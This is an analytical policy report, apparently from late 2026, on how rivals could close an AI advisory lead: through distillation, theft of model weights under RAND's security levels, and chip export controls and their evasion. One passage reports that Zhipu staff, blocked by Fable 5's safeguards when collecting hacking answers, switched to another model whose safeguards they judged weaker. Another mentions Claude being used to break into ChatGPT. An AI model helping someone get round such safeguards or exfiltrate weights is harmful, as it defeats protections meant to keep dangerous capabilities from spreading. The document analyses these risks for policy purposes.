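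Even one per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, and at 8,000 tokens each that is still three times the amount needed to distil R1 into Qwen. Losing the reasoning may hurt distillers more than losing the volume. A company can also buy saved conversations, as SenseTime did, and the developer then sees only the original customer's normal use. This is much harder to stop than direct querying, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

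The agencies' third recommended defence is to alter answers subtly when the developer suspects distillation, making them less useful as training data. Distillers already test the quality of the answers they collect, partly to detect this, but innocent customers usually don't, so altered answers could be dangerous for them. A foreign ministry that asks thousands of similar questions about trade negotiations might look like a distiller. If the developer quietly made the answers worse, the ministry would have no way of knowing that the advice it received was bad.

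Customers have already objected to a hidden change in an Anthropic model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly made the model less useful to people building frontier models, a restriction separate from its measures against distillation. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Willison describes a "huge outcry", and within days Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

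### Whether strategic judgement transfers

Strategic advice is harder to filter than mathematical solutions. If the teacher recommends a naval blockade, no program can check the recommendation, and the outcome may take years to appear. Even then, a good decision can turn out badly. The company in the earlier example, which kept only correct solutions, would have to train on the teacher's weak advice along with the strong. It would also have trouble with reinforcement learning, because it couldn't score the student's attempts reliably.

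People might not notice the difference between a good copy and a poor one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but on harder tests the models had barely improved outside the subjects their training data covered. They had learned ChatGPT's style more than its ability. Distillers now use much larger models and train them on reasoning as well as answers, so this result may be out of date for mathematics. It remains a serious warning about strategy, where people can easily mistake fluent advice for wise advice.

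There are also reasons to expect strategic judgement to transfer well. Strategic answers are hard for the leader to score too, and if it can't use reinforcement learning to improve its model's diplomacy, it may have to pay experienced diplomats to correct the answers one by one. A distiller could then copy the results cheaply. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation from a frontier model can help another model with dangerous biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, which suggests that general reasoning carries over as well. Anthropic gives few details and has an interest in making distillation sound dangerous, but if the finding is right, a rival could gain strategic ability from answers about programming.

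Kimi K3's failure to build complete attacks on software may show a limit of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained the model mainly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so its answers would have contained few examples of the skill. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The American models had made big gains in hacking only three months earlier, so Moonshot may have needed more time.

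Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, adds some support. While preparing it, Zhipu tried to collect hacking answers from Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to another American company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought were weaker. GLM-5.3 came out four weeks after Kimi K3 and could build complete attacks in some trials of a different test. Withholding answers seems to protect an ability from being copied only if every company with a comparable model withholds them. Such safeguards don't cover ordinary advice on negotiation or deterrence.

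The most likely result is a partial copy that has the teacher's general knowledge of strategy and much of its way of reasoning, but worse judgement in unfamiliar situations. Nobody has published an experiment on this. A useful one would distil a strong model's forecasts into a student model, then compare the two on events that neither could have known about.

A distilled adviser might also be easier for the leader to predict, because it would share some of the original model's habits, including its mistakes. The leader could give the original model the rival's side of a dispute to get some idea of what the rival's copy is recommending.

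## Theft of model weights

Someone who steals an AI adviser's weights gets the whole model, with the same judgement and mistakes, whereas distillation produces at best a partial copy. The thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but the leading American developers don't yet have the security to keep out a state that makes a serious effort.

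### Why the file is valuable and why its size matters

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a model's weights, stored in one file, are the product of all the developer's spending on computing, data and research. By one estimate, training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. To use a stolen file, a thief needs only computers to run it and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the file itself.

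The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K3, take up 1.4 terabytes if the developer stores each parameter in 4 bits (half a byte), or 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. Either version would fit on a portable drive, but even the smaller one contains as much data as 350 billion tokens of answers, at about four bytes per token.

Developers can use this difference as a defence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, gives the basic reasoning: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A cap on outgoing data therefore also works against attacks that the defenders haven't thought of. The time a thief needs depends on how much of the outgoing flow they can use:

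| Rate at which the thief can send data out | 1.4 terabytes | 2.8 terabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125 megabytes a second (a fast office connection) | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 16 days | 32 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |

At the lowest rate, the model would be obsolete long before the thief had all of it.

Popular public services can't set the cap that low. A service that sends its customers a trillion tokens a day sends about 4 terabytes, and a thief who could hide the stolen data in 1% of that traffic would have the smaller file in 35 days. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such caps would be extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought they would do little good and a lot of damage. Text compresses far more than weights do, so a developer can compress its answers and lower the cap accordingly.

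A cap on network transfers doesn't stop someone from leaving with data on a portable drive, so RAND's strictest security level includes rules that would prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

### RAND's framework

The 2024 study, for which RAND interviewed about 30 experts, supplied most of the vocabulary people now use for this problem. It lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four are ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, defeating access controls, and bypassing them, for instance by finding a less protected copy. The other five are attacking AI software, gaining access to isolated networks or private communications, entering sites physically, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. The physical category extends to armed break-in and military takeover.

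Strength in one category of security doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

RAND also defined five classes of attacker, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later reused in their study of stolen know-how. Each security level (SL) corresponds to one class:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
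| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Good commercial security products, used properly |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, and four independent layers of security |
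| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, with eight independent layers |

Whether a model needs SL4 or SL5 security depends partly on how much a rival wants it. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. Using one of that handful to steal a strategy model could cost up to $1 billion, which looks like a poor use of money if the model is on sale or the rival expects to have an equal one in six months. Theft looks much more worthwhile if the developer keeps its best model internal, as Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly begun to do.

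The largest operations also take years, longer than any model stays at the frontier. A state planning one would have to seek lasting access to a developer, then copy whichever model was best when it got in. Theft could therefore take several years for a state starting from nothing, or almost no time for one that already has people or software inside the developer.

The levels are a rough guide. RAND's experts broadly agreed on the security needed against amateurs and criminals, but not against states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

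### How secure developers are now

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put more than 100 security controls in place for its most capable models, including a preliminary cap on outgoing data. It acknowledged the limits of these measures, which were mainly meant to stop skilled non-state attackers.

That month, Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have some SL4 measures, and some were much further behind. The estimate was informal, but Thiergart worked with the companies' security staff. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, reviewed developers' public commitments. It noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had made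 no specific commitments for comparably dangerous models.

The newest evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but it doesn't refute the main finding that both companies are vulnerable to state hackers. In August, Anthropic's own risk report had put state attackers with novel methods, and sophisticated insiders, outside the scope of its current safeguards, and said no frontier developer could reliably stop them.

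In about 18 months, the estimates have moved from "between SL2 and SL3" to "about SL3". Attackers may have improved faster. Anthropic says that AI now lets lone operators run hacking campaigns that once took a state (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). If that is right, a company with SL3 defences may need to worry about some criminals as well as governments. Also in September, bug hunters in an authorised programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*).

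*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, warns that companies will build many new data centres outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. It adds that including security features from the start is cheaper than adding them later.

American theft of Chinese weights matters less for now, because Chinese developers publish most of their best ones. If they stopped publishing, the American government would have the same reasons to steal that the Chinese government has today. It also has plenty of experience with cyber operations. RAND cites press reports that American agencies carried out 231 of them in 2011.

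### The plan for SL5

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from the leading laboratories. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

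Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit within that network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and signed software can run. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave. The draft notes that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output its users need, and suggests ways to keep that output small, such as removing the model's reasoning from answers before they leave.

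Current AI chips lack some of the protections needed to secure model weights, and new hardware features take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also don't know whether anybody can adequately protect a long-distance link between two sites against a leading state. If nobody can, training a model across several data centres may become impractical.

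The six months needed to switch on SL5 are also a problem, because the gap it would protect is about as long. If a developer finished an exceptional model before it began switching on SL5, the model would be exposed for most of the time it remained exceptional.

Confidential computing keeps model weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so someone who controls the rest of the computer can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for full use. Irregular, a security company, has since worked with Anthropic on design principles for serving a model this way.

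### A secure data centre for a government's adviser

Model weights are hard to protect mostly because researchers experiment with them and millions of customers use them. A finished model run for only a few officials is much easier to secure.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes data centres built only to run AI models securely. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would leave out every feature the facility doesn't need and use mathematical proof to check the most important components. RAND says such a centre could meet SL5 and that builders could start today with proven technology. This is consistent with RAND's pessimism in 2024 because the new design gives up most of what makes a commercial AI service useful. It has few connections, its software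 stays fixed, and hardly anyone may enter.

A government's strategic adviser can work under these restrictions. If 1,000 officials each receive 20,000 tokens a day, the system needs to send out only about 80 megabytes a day. A thief who took over all of that capacity would need 48 years to extract a 1.4-terabyte file. Officials who handle secrets are already used to working in guarded rooms without their phones. Intelligence reports can enter through a one-way link, and the adviser doesn't need new features every week, as a commercial product does. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also makes a case for AI systems cut off from outside networks, and includes military strategy among their uses.

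Such a centre protects only the copy inside it. If a company trained the model and keeps another copy at SL3, a rival will steal that one. The secure centre would still protect the government's questions and anything the government had added through further training, but the model's general abilities would be no safer. To protect those, the government would need the developer either to secure its training computers as well or to delete its own copy after delivery. Few companies would agree to delete a model they hoped to sell.

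Fixed software also delays upgrades. Each new model has to go through inspection before the centre can use it, so the best-protected model could easily be several months older than the one on sale to the public. A government could keep the secure system for its most sensitive questions and use newer commercial models for the rest.

Construction could start soon, but it is unclear how many governments will pay for it. In 2025, Nevo proposed small inference-only pilots, partly to host government work and partly to provide emergency protection for models found after training to be unusually important. So far, the US standards agency has published a draft analysis of data-centre threats with basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as a step towards the Trump administration's planned standards for high-security AI data centres.

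### What the lack of known thefts shows

RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Neither leak seems to have involved a state or much skill, since authorised people already had the file and somebody passed it on.

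The accusations against China so far concern things other than model weights. Linwei Ding took documents about Google's computers, and the forum users who reached Mythos Preview could ask it questions but didn't have its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) explains that three US agencies were referring to distillation when they warned in September about Chinese companies extracting American AI capabilities.

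This silence is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. According to IAPS, Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in important American networks for months or years. A victim may also keep quiet to protect its reputation or watch the intruder.

The more likely a theft is to become public, the more reassuring it is that no case is publicly known. Someone who initially saw a 30% chance that a state had already stolen a frontier model should lower that to 24% assuming a quarter of such thefts become public, or to 8% assuming four-fifths do. RAND's interviews suggest that a quarter is closer to the truth.

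Public test scores suggest that no Chinese company has been selling a stolen frontier model as its own. If one had, the measured gap between the United States and China should have vanished for a while, and it hasn't. But a ministry could run a stolen model for years without affecting those scores, so the leading government might still believe it had a lead in AI strategic advice months after losing it.

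### How likely a theft is

Estimates of how likely model weights are to be stolen within a given period are hard to find. RAND rated the feasibility of each kind of attack from 1 to 5, but its ratings are for a single operation against a company with only basic security.

The closest thing to an estimate of the risk of theft is a security target. Some AI safety researchers call weights "state-proof" if a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal them within two years, which is roughly what they take SL5 to mean. Such an operation would still have a 10% to 20% chance of success. Critics with experience in high-security work think even this level of protection is unrealistic for a file in daily use, and doubt that companies would ever accept the necessary restrictions.

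A rival also needs to steal from only one developer. If three American developers had comparable models, and each independently faced a 10% to 20% risk of theft over two years, the chance that at least one would lose its weights would be 27% to 49%. Today's developers are two levels below SL5, so the chance that a top-priority operation would succeed against at least one of them is probably well above that range. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows whether such an operation is under way. A state estimating how long its lead will last should treat theft as likely if a rival makes it a priority, and should not take the lack of public reports as proof that the rival hasn't.

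### How a stolen model ages

A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. The stolen copy doesn't improve as the owner trains better models.

OpenAI's o3 illustrates how fast stolen weights can lose their advantage. Suppose Chinese agents had copied it on its release day, 16 April 2025, and a ministry in Beijing could use it at once. The best Chinese model was then DeepSeek-R1, which was four months behind, and the theft would have closed that gap. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5 would have reopened it in August, and Gemini 3 Pro would have widened it in November. On 27 January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which beat o3, so the stolen model would no longer have been the best in China.

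In this example, the theft gives China advice of o3's quality nine months early, but the two sides have equally good advice for less than four months. If the ministry needed two months to install the model, that period would shrink to less than two months. Since o3 was on sale from the first day, the real gain from stealing it would have been mostly privacy and unlimited use. A rival would gain more by stealing a model that its developer never sold, though the copy would fall behind newer models in the same way.

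To stay close to the leader, the rival has to steal again and again. Suppose the leader improves steadily, the rival's own models are always seven months behind, and each theft yields the leader's newest model, which takes two months to install. The rival uses whichever is better, its own model or the stolen one:

| Thefts per year | Rival's average lag |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7 months |
| One | 6 months |
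| Two | 4.9 months |
| Four | 3.5 months |

One theft a year helps a rival little, because for seven months out of 12 its own developers have a model at least as good as the stolen one. Frequent theft helps much more, but each attempt gives the owner another chance to notice and shut the intruder out. If every theft had a 20% chance of discovery, the rival would have a 41% chance of completing four unnoticed.

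Averages can also mislead, because a state that steals a model shortly before a crisis has advice nearly as good as its rival's when it needs it most. It may not care that the copy will be out of date within months.

Matching a stolen model also gets cheaper over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. If that rate holds, a developer with up-to-date methods could match a $200 million model for about $100 million after eight months and $50 million after 16.

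A theft could have more lasting effects in two ways. First, the rival's developers can train the stolen model further, or use its full probabilities to distil it into their own models, and so begin their next project from a higher level. They would gain more if they had also stolen the know-how behind it. Second, the stolen model could be one that can do AI research itself, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues had in mind for SL5. The rival could then put thousands of copies to work on the model's successor, provided it found the computers to run them.

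## Computing needs of an advisory system and the reach of chip export controls

A government that has obtained a model as good as its rival's still needs computers to run it, but almost any state could get enough computers to serve a few hundred officials. Export controls on chips therefore do little to stop a government from using a good model, but they do slow the companies that try to build one.

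### Fitting the model into memory

AI chips run a model quickly only if they can keep all its weights in their own fast memory. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", sections of the network that handle different kinds of text, and uses only 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of calculation, because each token uses only about 103 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. The chips must still hold all the weights in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

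According to the American chip company AMD (2026), the published file takes up 1.56 terabytes. That is a little more than four bits per parameter, because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely. AMD spread the file over eight of its MI355X chips. The weights and the working memory for a text of a million tokens together fill about 71% of the chips' combined memory.

| Chip | Chips for one copy of Kimi K3 | Their total memory |
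| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 2.5 terabytes |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 2.3 terabytes |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | 2.9 terabytes |
| Nvidia H200 (older) | 16 | 2.3 terabytes |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 32 | 4.1 terabytes |

The B300 and B200 figures come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes the H200 set-up, which joins two ordinary servers. For Huawei's chips, vLLM-Ascend's *Kimi-K3* gives instructions for four servers with 64 processors, which Huawei packages in pairs. Those servers have almost three times as much memory as the weights need, so fewer servers might be enough.

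A state with even fewer chips could use a smaller model. Kimi K2.6, one of the best Chinese models in April 2026, runs on a single Huawei server, according to vLLM-Ascend's *Kimi K2.6*.

### The bill for 500 officials

Suppose 500 officials each ask 50 questions a day, and the system uses a million tokens on each question. Most of those tokens are reports it reads and working notes it writes, and the official sees only a page or two. The system would use 25 billion tokens a day.

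UK AISI worked out what 100 million tokens cost in its simulated network attacks, at the developers' advertised prices. At the same rates, the officials' questions would cost:

| Model | 100 million tokens | One day | One year | One year at 100 times the volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $300 | $110,000 | $11 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $11,500 | $4.2 million | $420 million |
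| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $21,000 | $7.8 million | $780 million |

These rates are probably so low because a model carrying out a long attack keeps rereading its own history. A service can store the results of reading a text, which is called caching, and charge much less when the same text comes up again. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* lists Kimi K3's prices as $3 per million tokens of new text, $0.30 for cached text and $15 for text the model writes. If 90% of the tokens are cached, 8% are new and 2% are written, 100 million tokens cost $81. Without caching they would cost $324, and the ministry's yearly bill would rise from about $7 million to $30 million, which is still a small sum for a government.

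A ministry with secrets to protect would run the model on its own chips, and the number it needs depends mainly on how much the model writes. If the model writes 2 per cent of the 25 billion tokens it handles each day, it writes 500 million. Over a ten-hour working day, that is about 14,000 tokens a second. Reading adds less to the load than its volume suggests, because chips can process many tokens of a document at once, while a model normally writes one token at a time.

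One copy of Kimi K3 on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips generates 118 tokens a second for a single user, or 370 with a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead. Its total output is much higher when it serves many users at once. For older chips, a cautious assumption is that each copy generates 20 answers at once at 25 tokens a second each, or 500 in total. At that rate, the ministry needs 28 copies, which require about 450 H200s or, assuming the same speed per copy, about 900 Huawei chips.

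Chinese companies planned to make far more than that this year. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Huawei expected to produce 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and that the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Nine hundred chips are less than a tenth of one per cent of that combined output. If each copy running on Huawei chips ran at only a fifth of the assumed speed, the ministry would still need less than half of one per cent. China's total stock is larger than one year's output because it also includes imports and chips made in earlier years.

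### When one question takes a thousand agents

The estimate could be far too low if the best advice comes from thousands of agents working together. Some could search the archives while others play out the rival's possible replies and check each other's conclusions. At 100 times the volume, or 2.5 trillion tokens a day, the ministry would need about 90,000 Huawei chips on the same assumptions. That is 7% of Huawei and Cambricon's planned output for the year. If each copy ran at a fifth of the assumed speed, the share would rise to more than a third. But agents can work around the clock, and spreading the work over 24 hours would cut either share by more than half.

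Few questions justify using 1,000 agents. If the ministry used that many on each of its ten most important questions every day, and each agent used a million tokens, the extra load would be ten billion tokens a day, less than half the ordinary load. Searching the archives is also feasible. Ten million documents of 2,000 tokens each come to 20 billion tokens, so the system could read them all in about a day and then keep summaries.

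It is harder to say how much extra computing would improve the answers. In UK AISI's hacking tests, models got further into a simulated network as they used more tokens, up to a limit of 100 million per attempt. But GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until the 11th of 32 steps, then stalled. So extra computing helps with long tasks, but it may not make up for a weaker model.

Forecasting may benefit less. Suppose *n* agents forecast the same event and the system averages their answers. If each agent's typical error is σ and the errors have a correlation of ρ, then

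average squared error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so ρ is probably high. If ρ is 0.6, ten agents reduce the squared error by 36%, and 1,000 agents reduce it by only 40%. In the earlier example, an error of ten percentage points on events with a 70% chance raised the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22. Ten agents would lower it to 0.2164, and 1,000 agents would lower it to 0.2160.

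This arithmetic covers only agents that have the same information and differ by luck. An agent that searches may find a document that greatly changes the forecast, and more agents can search more places. They can also test more moves in a negotiation, which may be more useful than a slightly more accurate probability. Adding agents should therefore help most where there is a lot of unread material or many options to test, and least where everybody already knows the facts and the outcome is mostly luck. If adding agents helps a lot on most strategic questions, the side with more chips could continue to get better advice than its rival even when both have the same model.

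### Models too large for an ordinary server

Chips could also matter more if models keep growing. When several chips run a model together, they have to exchange results many times for every token, so slow connections leave them idle. Nvidia sells racks in which 72 chips work almost like a single chip, and one rack can hold a model of more than 20 trillion parameters. The United States doesn't let Nvidia sell these racks to China. On this argument, a Chinese ministry with a stolen 20-trillion-parameter model might have thousands of chips and still be unable to run it at a useful speed.

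Kimi K3 is weak evidence for the argument so far. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends linked systems of at least 64 chips for efficiency, but the model also runs on two joined H200 servers. The smaller setup wastes most of its chips' time, which is impractical for a company with millions of customers but acceptable for a ministry, especially if its officials are willing to wait until the next morning for an answer.

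Huawei also makes its own linked systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and has about 49 terabytes of memory, enough for a model many times larger than Kimi K3. Chan describes the performance of these systems as strong, though they use more power than comparable American ones. It is uncertain how many Huawei can build. A ministry might need only a few, while a company training such models and selling them to the public would need hundreds or thousands. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to think Chinese companies may fall behind than to think their government couldn't run a model it already had.

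### American controls at the end of 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and relaxed the policy for some older chips in January 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had normally refused licences for these chips, but it now considers each application separately under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covered Nvidia's H200, on conditions that included independent testing in the United States and safeguards against remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

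Six months later, a senior Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government was also holding back imports, but in August it let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

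In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than depend on better American ones. If he is right, China's chip shortage is partly the result of its own government's choice.

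#### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies have also used American chips in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that a company in Malaysia or Singapore had bought.

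A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its two main requirements. Exporters need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to sell to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

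Under the rule, computing is significant above a threshold of roughly 750 H100s or H200s, according to an estimate quoted in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). That many H200s could run 46 copies of Kimi K3, and the ministry with 500 officials needs 28. A front company could probably rent enough chips for the whole ministry without reaching the threshold. Renting would require the ministry to trust a foreign data centre with its secrets, so it would probably prefer chips at home, but a state without its own chip industry may have less choice.

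Smuggling is the other way to evade the controls. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is accused of helping to move hundreds of thousands of advanced processors into China. American authorities are conducting a criminal investigation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and nobody has proved the accusations in court. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres outside China.

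Export controls strict enough to constrain a large company can still have no effect on a ministry that needs far fewer chips. The 450 H200s in the example would fit in 57 servers. Even if inspectors caught nine shipments in ten, a determined government could probably collect 450 chips within a few months.

#### What China makes itself

Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market. Chan considers manufacturing the main limit on further growth. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes, so they use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes. This raises costs and ruins more chips. Even so, the factories aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

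### What a shortage of chips slows down

The November rule aims to make it harder for Chinese companies to "train advanced SI models", a phrase quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) A computing shortage is most visible in training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing to train R1 as OpenAI had used for o1, although the o1 figure is partly a guess.

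Export controls may hamper experiments more. AI companies use most of their computing to test ideas rather than for the final training of the models they release. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing for experiments than for final training, even though they can read about American methods and try to copy them. Some methods work only at large scale, so a company with few chips may not learn that they work until someone else has shown it.

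Mass deployment and research use the same chips, so a Chinese company that gains ten million customers has to buy more hardware or take some away from its researchers. This is one reason Chinese developers work hard on efficiency, for example by using fewer parameters for each token. The controls could leave Chinese businesses with slower or more expensive AI even when the best Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones.

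The chip shortage matters less for a small advisory service because a government can give it priority. If Beijing wants 900 chips for its foreign ministry, it can take them from a company that has 100,000, with little effect on the company. The shortage would affect the ministry only if it wanted to run vast numbers of agents all the time or train its own large model.

### How much the controls add to a lead

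Export controls could lengthen an American advisory lead by slowing the development of the next Chinese model, even if they can't stop Beijing from using the present one. American companies have far more money to spend on computing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, or $18 billion a year, about a ninth of the American companies' average.

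Such a gap can be roughly converted into a delay in months. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, as in the estimate for stolen know-how, and the rival's own computing doubles every year, then in two years the rival gains a factor of eight from methods and four from hardware. That is five doublings, each taking a little under five months. A rival with the same methods and a tenth of the leader's computing would need 3.3 doublings, or 16 months, to reach the leader's present level.

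Measured gaps are much shorter than that, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways. If distillation is worth a factor of four, the effective shortfall is only a factor of two and a half, and the delay is about six months. This is close to what the tests show, but the match is partly luck because every number in the calculation is rough. The same calculation implies that controls that halve a rival's computing add about five months to the time it needs to catch up, which would be a large addition to a lead of seven months.

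The effect could soon grow. Epoch AI wrote in April that the overall gap in computing had probably not changed much so far, but doubted that it would narrow over the next two or three years, because American companies were building enormous data centres while China struggled to make enough chips. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, a company with more chips can run more of these systems, so an early lead in computing could produce a growing lead in models.

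Critics of the controls can point out that Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders. Chan argues that the controls have slowed China in the short term but have also pushed it to build a chip industry that the United States can't cut off, which may speed up its progress later. Scarcity has also encouraged useful inventions. Moonshot says changes to Kimi K3's design, training methods and data made its training about two and a half times as efficient as its predecessor's. American companies can adopt such improvements too, so efficiency alone is unlikely to put China ahead, though China could end an American advisory lead without overtaking.

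The value of chip controls to a government therefore depends on how its rival gets its next model. If the leader's companies sell their best model, or another company publishes one as good, the rival doesn't have to train its own and needs only a few hundred chips to run it. If the leader keeps its model secret and guards it well, the rival has to train its own, and each halving of its computing power may delay it by several months. Chip controls would protect the lead most if the leader also controlled its models, and they would work better over the next year or two than after China's new factories reach full production.

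## Codebreaking advantages in the Second World War

A government that reads its rival's secret messages can learn what the rival is about to do. The best-documented examples come from the two world wars. In 1914 French codebreakers could read the cipher Berlin used with its ambassador in Paris. According to the CIA's *Development of Communications Intelligence*, they read the telegram containing Germany's declaration of war and garbled it so badly before delivery that the ambassador could not understand it.

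A codebreaking advantage lasts until the war ends or the rival changes its cipher, whether on a routine schedule or because it has learned of the break. An AI advisory lead ends when the rival gets something as good. Codebreaking is easier to lose in this respect, because Germany could stop Britain from reading its messages by issuing a new codebook, even if it couldn't read British messages itself. Codebreaking is also easier to hide, because a state can't see that somebody is reading its messages, while anyone can test an AI model that is on sale.

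### Room 40

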